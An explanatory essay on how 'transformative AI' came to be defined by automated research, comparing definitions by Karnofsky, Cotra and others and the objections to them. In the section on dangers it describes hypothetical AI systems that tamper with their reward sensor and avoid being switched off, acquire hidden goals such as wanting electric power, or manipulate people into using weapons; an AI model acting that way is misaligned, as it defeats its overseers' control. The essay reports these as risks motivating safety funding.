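# Why automated innovation is used as the milestone for transformative AI, and the objections to it

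## What "transformative AI" means and how automated research became its test

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The term comes from Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, which made risks from advanced AI a major priority in 2016. Its staff wanted a term for the kind of AI a funder should plan for, and they defined it by the AI's effect on the world rather than its resemblance to a human mind. Over the next five years they tried several ways to make the idea more precise. The automation of research became the central one, meaning AI that can do all the human work needed to advance science and technology.

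Much of the interest in the term comes from people who work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A technology that could change civilisation as much as farming or steam power did could also cause harm on that scale, so funders would want to know roughly when to expect it.

Some of the definitions use rates of economic growth, and small differences in a rate compound into large differences in output. An economy doubles in about 35 years if it grows by 2% a year, in about 23 years at 3%, and in less than three years at 30%. Over 35 years, an economy growing at 30% would become nearly ten thousand times larger. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, puts growth in output per person in the richest economies at about 2% a year since 1900. Gross world product, the value of everything the world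 economy produces in a year, grows somewhat faster, at roughly 3%, because it also reflects population growth and poorer countries catching up.

### Capability, deployment and outcome

Someone who asks whether a powerful kind of AI has arrived may be asking about capability, deployment or outcome. Capability is what a system could do if people set it to work, deployment is where people have put it to work, and outcome is what has changed in the world as a result. Suppose a company trains a model that can design new drugs from start to finish, then keeps it on its own servers while lawyers argue over liability. The capability exists, but the model is barely deployed and no patient has yet received a better medicine.

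Capability, deployment and outcomes also require different evidence. A laboratory can test a capability directly, and sales and usage figures show deployment. Outcomes may take years to appear in the statistics, and even then somebody has to work out how much of the change the AI caused. Each definition of transformative AI sets its threshold at one of these three stages or at a mixture of them, and much of the confusion about the term comes from people switching between them without noticing.

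### The two definitions of 2016

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, set out the term "transformative AI" in a blog post, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He argued that the largest changes in history, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, had each permanently altered the nature of civilisation, and that both seemed to owe much to new technologies and ideas that people had developed by applying their intelligence. His original account included two ways AI might bring about a change as large. One was broad automation, in which AI might outperform people in a wide array of jobs and remade the economy. The other was automated research, in which AI might contribute so much to science or engineering, perhaps in a single field, that some transformative technology arrived far sooner than anyone expected.

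Karnofsky's first definition, which he called rough and conceptual, covers any AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than)" the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because the definition depends on AI's effects, an observer could apply it with confidence only once the transition was well under way, and would also have to judge what had caused it.

Since that leaves a great deal to judgment, he added a more detailed definition. Under it, AI is transformative if it fits one or more of these descriptions:

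- AI systems that could fulfil all the necessary functions of human scientists, without human help, in developing another technology or set of technologies, where people ultimately come to credit that technology as the main driver of a transition on the scale of the two revolutions.
- AI systems that could perform, unaided and at a cost similar to that of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most full-time jobs worldwide, or for more than half of all wages, or both.
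- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology with AI at its core that becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition itself.

I'll call these the research clause, the jobs clause and the technology clause. The jobs clause measures capability, with a limit on cost, and the technology clause measures outcome. The research clause combines the two. It concerns what AI systems *could* do without people. Karnofsky chose "could" carefully because he thought human scientists might well go on working beside such systems, and that the two together might make faster progress than the systems alone. He included "unaided" to clearly distinguish the systems he had in mind from those that existed in 2016. But the clause also requires the resulting technology to have had its effect on history, so nobody could say, on the day a system passed its tests, that it had met the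 clause.

Karnofsky acknowledged that neither definition strictly implies the other. An AI that could do most jobs would satisfy the jobs clause even if no employer ever adopted it and it changed nothing. Conversely, human scientists might invent something that transforms civilisation using AI tools that could never have done the whole job themselves. The AI would arguably have brought about the transition, but it would not meet the research clause. Karnofsky claimed only that anything that met the detailed definition would "quite likely" meet the rough one. He based his forecasts on the detailed definition because it helps people imagine how they would judge, at some future date, whether transformative AI had arrived.

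He also meant the term to be mostly less restrictive than others, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at any intellectual task. A system could qualify without consciousness, emotions or many human abilities. One of his examples is a system that reads the scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments to test them. Another speeds up one very important area of science but is limited everywhere else. AI that greatly improves surveillance by interpreting masses of data with little human labour might also count, depending on how it played out.

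### How large a change

Most people who met the rough definition underestimated it, or so Open Philanthropy found. In 2019 Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, put part of the blame on talk of a "4th industrial revolution", a phrase that sounds similar and typically stands for something much smaller. Luke Muehlhauser, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution was far larger than the change around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. It was also far larger than the second and third industrial revolutions, so a development on the scale of electrification or the computer would fall short of the mark. (He left out the agricultural revolution because most of it happened before anyone kept records.)

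The charts are slightly inconsistent with the 2016 post. One of Karnofsky's examples was an AI that sped up science about as much as the Scientific Revolution had, but Muehlhauser used the Scientific Revolution as an example of an event that falls below the threshold. Faster science might later lead to a much bigger change, but then the later change, rather than the faster science, would meet the definition.

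Open Philanthropy had forecast at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. A note to Muehlhauser's piece explains that this need not mean the full impact would have happened by then, only that there was a decent chance it would be more or less locked in. An AI system could therefore count as transformative before the curves on the charts had moved, provided that someone could tell they were bound to move. This makes the outcome test partly a judgment about what the system can do and how it is likely to be used.

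### Tenfold growth, and the condition attached to it

Ajeya Cotra, a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, needed a target she could forecast. Her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) announced a study, often called Bio Anchors, that uses comparisons with the human brain and evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI. *Grokking Bioanchors*, Epoch AI's guide to the study, gives its basic definition of transformative AI as AI that has "at least as profound an impact" on the course of the world as the Industrial Revolution had.

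To make that measurable, Cotra interpreted it as a tenfold acceleration in world economic growth. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a podcast interview with Filan (2021), she explained that the economy now doubles about every 25 years and would instead double every two and a half. Annual growth would rise from a little under 3% to a little over 30%.

According to Davidson's figures, annual growth in world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, and then a few hundred years to rise from 0.3% to 3%. A rise to 30% would be another tenfold increase, so "tenfold" is a reasonable translation of "comparable to the industrial revolution", at least for growth.

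Cotra's written definition includes a condition that is easily lost when people repeat it. The software must cause a tenfold acceleration in economic growth, assuming that people use it everywhere that doing so would be economically profitable. The definition therefore measures the software's capability, in terms of the growth it would cause under that assumption, rather than the growth it actually causes. Software can still qualify if a profession refuses to use it or a firm is slow to reorganise around it.

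This capability is relative to an economy, though. Whether a system covers its costs depends on the price of computing, the wages of the people it would replace and what other technology already exists. A program that is transformative when chips are cheap might not be if they were expensive. Cotra's description to Filan was also relative to an economy. She said a transformative model was one that, dropped into the world of that day, would double the economy within a couple of years and keep growth accelerating. A model that would have done so in 2020 might do much less in a later economy that already had good AI.

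The word "profitable" also leaves it unclear whether software that governments ban can count as transformative. It can if "profitable" ignores legal penalties. If it means profitable after fines and the risk of prison, a severe enough ban makes the software unprofitable everywhere, so the condition assumes no use at all and the software doesn't qualify. The first reading suits Cotra's purpose better, because she was forecasting when a technology would become possible.

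People also adopt AI for reasons other than profit. A government may use it to watch its citizens and stay in power, and an army may buy autonomous weapons. Such uses could change the course of history while adding little to world output, so the growth test would miss them.

A definition that assumes people use the software wherever it would be profitable is also hard to test, because nobody can observe the result until people actually use it that way. Suppose a very capable system appears and growth stays at 3%. One economist says that the system is not transformative, and another says that firms have not yet adopted it. They cannot tell from the growth figures alone who is right.

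In the interview, Filan raised a related worry that a definition based on impact might make it hard to know what one is talking about, because it leaves open what the program looks like and even what it does. Cotra agreed that this was a drawback but defended the definition. It let Open Philanthropy describe what it cared about without first settling whether AI would come as one unified program or as something more spread out, like the industrial revolution. It also avoided arguments about whether a machine could have feelings or love. When she and her colleagues thought about strategy, they used more specific pictures of AI.

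In her forecast, she mainly imagined a single trained model that would cause the transition if people deployed many copies of it everywhere. It had to be general-purpose, though it might fall short of full AGI. Her reference point was a virtual worker who could do the range of things a human remote worker does, about as well, as quickly and as cheaply. She believed that such a worker would be enough and that something slightly less capable might do. This example concerns labour in general and doesn't depend on research, since a remote worker can be an accountant as well as a researcher.

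Cotra forecast an earlier step, the year in which developers could afford the computation to train such a model. She explained that this date could be too late as a proxy, because a collection of specialised models might transform the world before any single model could. It could also be too early, because a shortage of data or suitable training environments might delay a model whose computation developers could already afford. Her forecast, with a median around 2050, has held up poorly. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later retrospective on the study, calls a timeline centred on the 2050s no longer plausible and places most current discussion between the late 2020s and the 2040s. This does not count against the definition, which does not depend on the date.

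### Growth above 30% a year

Tom Davidson, a colleague of Cotra's, asked whether economics gave good grounds for dismissing forecasts like hers. He defined "explosive growth" as growth of gross world product above 30% a year. Because this definition refers only to an outcome, it has the advantage that a statistician could check it without knowing anything about AI. But meeting it would not by itself show whether AI was the cause.

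Davidson connected the threshold to AI by summarising Cotra's definition of transformative AI as AI that drives gross world product to grow at roughly 20–30% a year. (The two thresholds do not quite match, since growth of 25% would satisfy the summary but fall short of explosive growth.) The summary omits the condition about profitable use, and one step of Davidson's reasoning depends on that omission. He wrote that if there were strong economic reasons to expect growth of about 3% a year until 2100, they would rule out explosive growth and therefore the development of transformative AI this century. That follows only from his version of the definition. Under Cotra's definition, developers might build transformative AI in 2040, governments might keep it out of most of the economy, and growth might stay at 3% for the rest of the century.

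Davidson found no such reasons, so the gap barely affects his conclusion that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. But the gap does show how easily a conditional test becomes a prediction about the economy when someone shortens it.

### Automating all of research

Also in 2021, Karnofsky made research the focus of a series on his blog, Cold Takes. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, he loosely defined transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring about a new and qualitatively different future, and referred readers to Cotra's study for a fuller definition. He then singled out one kind of AI that he believed could be transformative: systems able to take over more or less all the "human activities needed to speed up" progress in science and technology. He called this PASTA, short for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. A plainer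 name is automated innovation. It may be one system or many that together do the work.

The research clause of 2016 was about developing a particular technology or set of technologies, and it required people to credit that technology with a historic transition. Automated innovation is broader, covering the human part of research and development as a whole, and has no such requirement. This definition measures whether a set of AI systems is capable of doing that work, whatever the world then makes of the results.

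Karnofsky sketched how developers might train such systems to read papers, write notes, design experiments and write instructions for them, and design manufacturing processes. Some systems would judge whether a paper was original or contained errors, and others would manage the rest. He expected different AI systems to take over different tasks, each with its own source of revenue, until eventually a set of them could do everything in science and technology that had formerly needed a person. He did not expect this to come from a single deliberate project.

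He chose research because he thought the supply of human minds limits the pace of innovation and that AI of this kind would lift the limit. He also wanted to rid the debate over AGI of what he called unnecessary baggage, since he thought something narrower than AGI would be enough to make this the most important century in history. How much narrower is debatable, because a set of systems that can replace every chemist, engineer and laboratory manager can presumably do a lot of other work too.

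In a companion piece, *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Karnofsky put the probability that the world would see something "PASTA-like enough" to qualify as transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. He still cared about transformative AI, but the ability to automate research had become the way to recognise it. He also drew on a survey of 352 AI researchers that had asked about something stronger, machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. He reasoned that such machines would pass his test because they could do research too.

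A later Open Philanthropy report continued the shift from defining advanced AI by its outcomes to defining it by its capabilities. The report extended Cotra's framework to forecast AGI, which it defined, without specifying a growth rate, as AI that could readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks.

### Four cases that separate the definitions

In the future that Karnofsky and Cotra mainly had in mind, developers build AI that can do all research, the world puts it to use, and economic growth rises tenfold or more. That future meets every definition, so it hardly matters which one a forecaster picks. The definitions give different answers when one of those steps is missing. The table below shows four such cases, on the assumption that employers widely use the AI that does most jobs and that economic growth stays about where it was in the surveillance case.

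| Case | Karnofsky's rough definition (2016) | Karnofsky's detailed definition (2016) | Cotra's tenfold growth, with her condition (2020) | Davidson's growth above 30% (2021) | Automated innovation (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that does most jobs but no research | Probably | Yes, by the jobs clause | Only if growth rises tenfold | Only if growth passes 30% | No |
| AI that could do all research, but that governments forbid anyone to use | No | Doubtful by the research clause; yes if it could also do most jobs | Yes, if "profitable" ignores the ban | No | Yes |
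| A surveillance system that entrenches a regime | Only if the change is as large as the two revolutions | By the technology clause, on the same condition | No | No | No |
| A narrow system that makes one decisive discovery | Yes, if the discovery leads to a large enough transition | By the research clause, if the system did all the scientists' work | Only if growth rises tenfold | Only if growth passes 30% | No |

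An AI that does most jobs would put hundreds of millions of people out of their present work, and it would be odd not to call that transformative. It is less clear whether such an AI would meet the definitions based on economic growth. Replacing workers could raise output once without changing the growth rate, or it could let the economy grow much faster for a long time. Economists would have to settle which would happen before anyone could apply those definitions.

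The research clause is hard to apply to the forbidden research system because it ties a capability to a later outcome. The system *could* do everything human scientists do in developing a technology, but the clause also requires that technology to become the driver of a great transition. If nobody is allowed to run the system, that may never happen. Or human scientists may develop the same technology themselves twenty years later, and the idle system would then seem to satisfy the clause despite having played no part, which Karnofsky surely did not intend.

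Neither growth definition counts the surveillance system as transformative. For someone concerned with existential risk, this is the most troubling row in the table, because a regime that nobody could ever remove might permanently and drastically reduce humanity's potential, and it could arise in an economy growing at 2% a year. Karnofsky's technology clause was meant to cover such a case, but Cotra's growth test and automated innovation have no equivalent.

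Cotra's condition assumes that the *software* is widely used. But a narrow system that makes a single great discovery may finish its work in one run, after which the discovery, rather than the software, has to spread. Cotra's wording doesn't allow for the possibility that regulators or habit keep the discovery out of use. The growth would also be hard to attribute, because people might credit the AI, the new technology, or the scientists who thought of asking the question.

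In all four rows, the rough definition and automated innovation lead to opposite conclusions whenever the rough definition's conditions hold. These are unusual cases, chosen to show where the two differ. Still, a funder who plans around automated innovation is betting that such cases are unlikely, or that it can watch for them by other means.

### The complaint that the term is vague

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, agree with Open Philanthropy that "transformative AI" is a better term than AGI or human-level AI, because AI might have very large effects without resembling a person. But they complain that writers who use the term are often unclear about what would count. They compare four definitions. Karnofsky's rough definition, and a similar one by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, refer to the industrial revolution without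 explaining what a comparable change would be. An earlier definition by Dafoe refers to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power without specifying which changes are radical. Michael Horowitz's covers everything between narrow, single-task AI and superintelligence, which is a very wide range. Meanwhile, Deloitte, the Brookings Institution and the White House were describing existing AI as "transforming" finance, the world or American life.

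Their alternative starts from the history of technology. What transformative changes have in common, they suggest, is that they are practically irreversible: no motivated group could undo them, whatever will, knowledge and resources it had. Changes of this kind differ in breadth, meaning how many parts of life they touch, and in extremity, meaning how large they are for their time. From these features Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone build three levels:

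- Narrowly transformative AI could lead to practically irreversible change mainly in one domain, such as warfare or education. The historical parallel is the effect of nuclear weapons on war.
- Transformative AI could lead to such change across most important aspects of life. The parallels are electricity and the internal combustion engine, and a sign of it would be a pervasive rise in productivity.
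- Radically transformative AI could do all that and also bring radical changes in the measures people use for human progress and well-being, or reverse trends that had seemed irreversible. The parallels are the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

Graded levels let an analyst say that AI has permanently changed warfare without claiming that civilisation has entered a new age. They also cover surveillance, which the growth definitions ignore. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone place surveillance at the narrow level, but concede that one might argue for a higher level if it produced robust authoritarianism. They think AI that automates substantive parts of the scientific process, rather than all of it, might be enough for the highest level.

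The scheme creates a new confusion, because what Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI" matches only the radical level. The term therefore means something on the scale of electricity in one literature and something on the scale of the industrial revolution in the other. The original complaint also still applies to the highest level, since "radical changes" to the measures of progress has no number attached. All three levels depend on *potential* impact, because nobody can be certain in advance what a system will do to society. Cotra's condition also relies on potential impact, but she specified how much use to assume, and the scheme does not.

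The forum post *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* goes further and calls both AGI and transformative AI bad targets for forecasting, mostly because they are vague or fail to capture what people care about. World output grew by a much larger factor in the eighty years after 1940 than from 1760 to 1840, the usual dates for the industrial revolution, and much of the later growth could not have happened without software. "Comparable to the industrial revolution" is therefore vague enough that, on one reading, transformative software is already several decades old. Muehlhauser's charts rule out that reading if one compares the size of each break with what came before, but the definition alone doesn't specify that comparison. In his piece on whether the world is "trending toward" transformative AI, Karnofsky acknowledges that there is no clear metric of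 "transformativeness" that rises each year and could be extrapolated to a date.

Automated innovation seems a firmer test because AI systems either can or cannot do the work involved, but the definition doesn't specify the size of the speed-up. It refers to the activities needed to speed up science and technology, which could mean a slight speed-up or a hundredfold one. A critic can therefore accept that AI will one day do all research but deny that progress will then jump. A scientist from a century ago might say that machines already do most of what science involved then, from calculations to illustrations, and that growth has stayed steady. Going from 90% to 99% automation could also take years without a dramatic change in growth.

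Karnofsky answers that the last step differs from the earlier ones. Today's computers contribute to innovation, but people remain the bottleneck, and the human population grows only so fast. Once AI can do everything that innovation needs, including finding better and cheaper ways to make more such AI, new ideas lead to more AI systems, which produce more new ideas, and a shortage of people no longer slows the loop. On this view, the effects of partial automation are a poor guide to those of full automation. But this is a claim about what automated innovation would cause, and it is not part of the definition. Karnofsky wrote that such systems *could* bring about explosive progress, so a system might fully pass his test and leave the growth rate largely unchanged.

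## Why funders concerned with existential risk adopted this milestone

Karnofsky argued for the milestone in several posts between 2016 and 2021. His argument has five premises: that a funder should look for the causes where the most is at stake; that AI could change the world on that scale without matching people at everything; that automating research is the most likely way for it to do so; that a burst of new technology would be dangerous; and that a funder needs an event whose date it can estimate. Someone could accept some of these premises and reject others, and each faces a different objection.

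### Ranking causes by impact

Open Philanthropy judges a cause partly by its importance, which Karnofsky defines as how many people it affects and how deeply. By that measure, a machine's importance depends on its effects on people, however much or little it resembles them. A program that could pass for human would matter little to a funder if it changed nobody's life. A year earlier, the funder had instead framed the problem by comparing machines with people. Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2015), its first brief look at the subject, describes algorithms that could perform "many or even all of the cognitive tasks that humans perform".

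Karnofsky also thought a funder should ask about the most extreme outcome it can imagine, even an unlikely one. In US policy, that meant a reform worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. For AI, he asked what the most significant developments in history were and whether anything in this cause could compare. He thought nothing could in most of the causes Open Philanthropy worked on, but he saw a serious possibility that AI could, so he compared its potential impact to the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

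The interest in unlikely extremes comes from an approach Karnofsky set out in *Hits-based giving* (2016). Suppose one $1 million grant is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths, while another $1 million grant has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. The expected number of deaths prevented is the same (0.1 × 5,000 = 500), so a funder who maximises expected value has no reason to prefer the safe grant. Open Philanthropy is willing to back work that is more than 90% likely to fail if success would do enough good. Precedents for this approach include the Rockefeller Foundation's research on crop yields, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution and saving over a billion people from starvation, and Katharine McCormick's funding of early research on the contraceptive pill.

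The arithmetic only works if the probabilities are roughly right. If the second grant's chance of success is 1%, it prevents 50 deaths on average and the safe grant is ten times better. Hits-based giving also gives up several usual checks on such mistakes. Karnofsky does not require strong evidence before funding or defer to expert opinion, and he accepts some risk of a bubble of like-minded friends reinforcing one another's views. He replies that most past hits also lacked strong evidence beforehand, and that staff can compensate by studying a field deeply and looking for the best counterarguments. But people remember those hits because they worked. The forum post *How many hits does hits-based giving get* proposed a study of the question. For AI risk, funders might be unable to tell an unlucky bet from a mistaken one for decades.

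There is no agreed scale for impact this large, either. The forum post *The wild and wacky claims of Karnofsky’s most important century* objects that Karnofsky gives no criteria for a century's importance that are independent of the facts about this century. Without such criteria, nobody can compare two centuries, and a critic can't say precisely where the argument fails. This is a fair criticism of the slogan "most important century", but it matters less for the funding decision, because a funder only has to make a rough comparison between AI and the other things it could pay for now.

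### Some human abilities may be enough

In 2016, Karnofsky found AGI too narrow a target because it left out systems such as one that speeds up an important science and does little else. He wanted the definition of transformative AI to include such systems for two reasons. First, they might bring benefits and risks quite different from those of AGI and still deserve a funder's attention. Second, the more routes there are to transformative AI, the more likely it is that one of them succeeds soon.

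If every AGI would count as transformative, and some lesser systems would too, then transformative AI is at least as likely as AGI by any given date. Karnofsky used similar reasoning to interpret surveys of AI researchers. In the one he found most useful, Müller and Bostrom (2014) asked when there would be a 10% chance of AI that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. Karnofsky thought transformative AI would mostly be easier to achieve than this, so he took the answers as modest support for a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. He acknowledged that even an AI of the kind described in the survey would only probably count as transformative, so the inference is not certain.

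In 2021, Karnofsky complained of "unnecessary baggage" in the AGI debate without saying what it included, but his 2016 post had already set aside the question of whether AI would have human-like consciousness or emotions. People could argue about that question indefinitely without learning when AI might speed up science or what a funder should do about it.

All this supports the broad 2016 definition better than it supports automated innovation. Automated innovation excludes several of the routes that the broad definition allowed, and what remains may be nearly as demanding as AGI. The forum post *4 key assumptions in AI safety* argues that AI will probably keep gaining human capabilities and cross a dangerous threshold before anyone builds a "true AGI", and it also calls automated innovation too narrow a definition of transformative AI. On that view, a funder that took the date of automated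 innovation as its deadline could act too late. Karnofsky never proposed waiting for the milestone before acting, which weakens the objection, but the forecast could still make the danger look further off than it is.

### New technology drove the earlier revolutions

Karnofsky singled out research because he thought new technologies and ideas had largely driven both the agricultural and industrial revolutions. If he was right, AI that could produce them would directly supply the main driver of such revolutions.

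Automated innovation would also affect many fields at once. Karnofsky listed other developments that might transform the world, including far better control over the human body and brain, very cheap clean energy, radically improved manufacturing, and social science good enough to redesign institutions. He doubted that most of these were much more likely than transformative AI over the next 20 years. More importantly, unexpectedly strong progress in AI could speed up almost any of them, whereas cheap energy, for example, wouldn't discover a cancer drug.

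He argued that a third revolution was not too outlandish to plan for, because two had happened in roughly the last 10,000 years, one of them within the last 300. Each had sped up innovation, which arguably made another more likely.

Two revolutions are a small sample, though, and they don't show that automating research is the most likely way to get a third. Karnofsky's 2016 account included another way, AI that outperforms people in a wide range of jobs, and the history he cites doesn't show which of the two is more likely. He also credited the revolutions to both the discovery and the proliferation of new technology. Just as people still had to lay railway track after the steam engine was invented, someone or something would still have to build what AI discovered.

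In *Weak point in "most important century": full automation*, Karnofsky identifies the reliance on full automation as the weakest point in his argument. He maintains that his conclusions follow if AI can do everything that scientific and technological advancement needs, then asks what happens if it can do only 99%. The shortage of people that automated innovation was supposed to end might continue in the last 1% and hold back the rest. Defining the milestone as complete automation protects the argument from this objection, but the world might spend decades at 99%, change a great deal, and never reach the event that the funder is planning for.

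### Faster invention could be dangerous

Karnofsky expected the consequences of AI to be mostly good, but in a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity*, he described two kinds of risk that could become global catastrophes. One is misuse. AI might speed up the development of an enormously powerful technology, and terrorists or an authoritarian government might get hold of it. He thought the damage could be nearly limitless, and possibly permanent.

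The other is accident, in which an AI system pursues the goal its designers specified rather than the one they intended. For example, a capable enough system trained to maximise a reward signal might tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, so that it always shows the maximum, and then avoid being switched off for as long as possible. This would be a correct solution to the problem as the engineers formally specified it. Both kinds of risk get worse if AI improves quickly and unexpectedly, because society has less time to anticipate and adapt to the dangers.

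Karnofsky also considered mass job losses but made them a lower priority. He expected them to come gradually, do less extreme damage than misuse or accidents, and be less neglected by others. This ranking fits the later move from jobs to research as the test of transformative AI, although he gave other reasons for the move.

In the post that introduced automated innovation, Karnofsky imagines it leading to devastating bioweapons or robot armies. People might use these for their own purposes, or AI systems might manipulate people into using them. He also explains how an AI that does research could acquire strange aims. Advancing technology and making money often bring control over more electric power. A system rewarded in training for doing these things might come to want electric power for its own sake, and people might not notice until the system was very capable.

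Cold Takes' *The Most Important Century*, the collected version of the 2021 series, extends the worry to the very long run. Karnofsky sees a good chance that humans will stop being the main force in world events this century, and that whatever replaces them will create extremely stable civilisations that fill the galaxy for billions of years. If that is right, people alive now have the last chance to shape how the transition happens. A society might stay fixed for that long through the use of digital people, computer simulations as conscious as we are. Whoever designed their virtual surroundings could program those surroundings to reset whenever society began to change in an unwanted way, for example if a certain religion lost its dominance. Karnofsky says such a future could go many different ways, and that it's very unclear whether it would be good or bad.

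Lock-in is the part of the case that most directly concerns existential risk, since a permanently bad society would count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. It also has the least support. In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, Karnofsky calls his main discussion of the idea "pretty hand-wavy" and says that no in-depth technical report backs it up. But even without lock-in, the risk of an engineered pandemic that killed most of humanity would be reason enough for a funder to worry about a burst of new technology.

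Faster research also produces better defences, and this objection is harder to answer. *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety*, by Alexander Berger and Emily Oehlsen of the funder's staff, gives the example of cheap high-throughput sequencing, which made it feasible to search wastewater for a wide range of unfamiliar pathogens. So besides speed, the premise requires that dangerous technologies arrive before the defences against them, or that institutions respond more slowly than either. Karnofsky's companion post suggests the second, saying that rapid progress makes it harder for society to prepare. He adds that a globally catastrophic accident makes sense only for certain kinds of AI, not for everything he would count as transformative.

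### A date to plan around

In 2021 Karnofsky wrote that the year transformative AI arrives was probably the single number he would most like to estimate well. He first gave a probability in 2016, writing that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. He was fairly confident that the most thorough possible investigation would also put the chance at 10% or more, and highly confident that it would put it at 1% or more.

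The estimate made AI a higher priority for Karnofsky, though he would still have made it a focus area if the chance had been negligible. He considered twenty years urgent because philanthropy often works by supporting the slow growth of a field, which can take decades to pay off. The estimate also weakened an objection that had once impressed him, that current safety research would be useless because AI would look completely different by the time it mattered. Even allowing for the 90% chance that nothing transformative would happen in that period, he judged that more was at stake in AI than in any US policy issue the organisation had taken on. In 2016 he was mainly risking the time of senior staff, which was scarcer than money.

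Karnofsky put little weight on trends in computing power. He also put little weight on surveys, because he thought researchers were answering off the cuff. His main evidence was a long series of conversations with three technical advisers: Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. With three other early-career researchers, they listed "core open problems", the kinds of reasoning that people could do and AI could not. The list did not look especially long, many of the problems might share a solution, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. Taken together, the group's opinions pointed to a probability of 10% or more.

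One objection is that planning around such a number resembles Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff can justify almost anything. Karnofsky himself had raised this objection to earlier arguments for work on AI risk. He now replied that his investigation could have reached the opposite conclusion, for instance if the list of open problems had been longer and more varied. He also did not give every exciting technology a 10% chance, and put the chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years at 5% or less.

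That is a good answer to Pascal's mugging, but it doesn't address whether Karnofsky asked the right people. The three advisers were his friends, and he acknowledged that they weren't a representative sample. He also said that he couldn't hope to convince outsiders, because so much of his view came from conversations that nobody had written up. According to the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he wrote the 2021 series partly because he and his colleagues were making very big decisions based on a belief that he couldn't point to anywhere in writing.

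The 2016 estimate was for transformative AI in the broad sense. Open Philanthropy made AI a priority five years before Karnofsky centred his forecasts on automated innovation, so that milestone cannot have been the reason the funding began. The narrower milestone gave later forecasts a more definite target, and by then Karnofsky was forecasting about a two-thirds chance by 2100.

### What has happened to "AGI"

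In 2016, AGI was a poor target because it required too much capability. Ten years later, Cotra complains that people have begun to apply the term to AI that can do too little. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, she describes a panel on the future of AI at a DealBook event in New York. The moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do, and asked whether it was more likely than not by 2030. Seven or eight of the ten panellists raised their hands. He later asked whether AI would create or destroy more jobs over the next ten years, and eight of the ten expected it to create more.

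Cotra was in neither group, so the at least seven votes for AGI and eight for job creation came from the other nine people, and six or more of them must have held both opinions. The two don't strictly contradict each other, since AI that could do everything might at first be too expensive to use widely, or employers might be slow to adopt it. But when she asked, the panellists backed away from the definition instead of making these arguments, wondering what AGI really meant and suggesting that we more or less have it already.

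According to Cotra, some people reason that if AGI arrived two years ago, or will arrive next year, and nothing much has changed, then it must not be a big deal. They expect 2050 to differ from today about as much as today differs from 2000. Cotra thinks there is a pretty good chance that the difference will be as large as the one between today and the age of hunter-gatherers.

She would rather ask how much AI will speed up science, technology and physical production. Her impression, from many conversations rather than a survey, is that people's answers correlate very strongly with how worried they are about AI. This doesn't establish which belief comes first. The question is still more practical than asking about AGI, because a chatbot that merely converses well wouldn't fulfil a prediction of a tenfold speed-up.

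The meaning of "transformative AI" has drifted in the same way. In a reading list published in October 2024, Open Philanthropy staff described it as systems that "could match or surpass human intelligence" and dramatically alter the course of civilisation. This description keeps the original idea of a dramatic effect on civilisation, but brings back the comparison with people that Karnofsky had tried to remove.

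### How funders use the term now

In October 2025, shortly before renaming itself Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy changed the name of its AI programme from "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" to "Navigating Transformative AI". According to Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025), the funder wanted to correct some people's impression that it opposed AI or technological progress generally. The new name also left room for grants that help people realise AI's largest benefits. The vast majority of the money still goes to reducing the risk of catastrophe, through technical safety research, governance and policy work, and training and support for people in the field. "Transformative" suits this wider remit because it describes the size of a change without implying that the change is good or bad.

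EA Funds, a smaller grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the ways of doing the most good, made a similar choice in 2026. It announced a Transformative AI Fund as the team behind its Long-Term Future Fund closed that fund down. The older fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. The new one starts with about $1 million and expects to make mostly early-stage grants of under $150,000. It takes a hits-based approach, expecting most grants to achieve little and an occasional great success to make up for the rest. For now, it will support work on biological and nuclear risks only where they overlap with AI.

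EA Funds will also consider a few grants on digital sentience, the possibility that AI systems have experiences of their own. Karnofsky had set consciousness aside as irrelevant to AI's impact. But if AI systems can be conscious, they may be among those the technology affects, and a measure that counts only people would leave them out.

Neither announcement defines transformative AI or mentions automated research as the test for it. Both funders use the term to name a field of work, and a grantmaker doesn't need an exact threshold to decide whether to pay for a safety workshop. Open Philanthropy also says in the reading list that it has no institutional view on AI and that its programme staff often disagree, so the case above should not all be treated as official policy. The milestone is part of particular people's forecasts and arguments, which influenced where the money went.

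### Paying for growth while fearing an explosion

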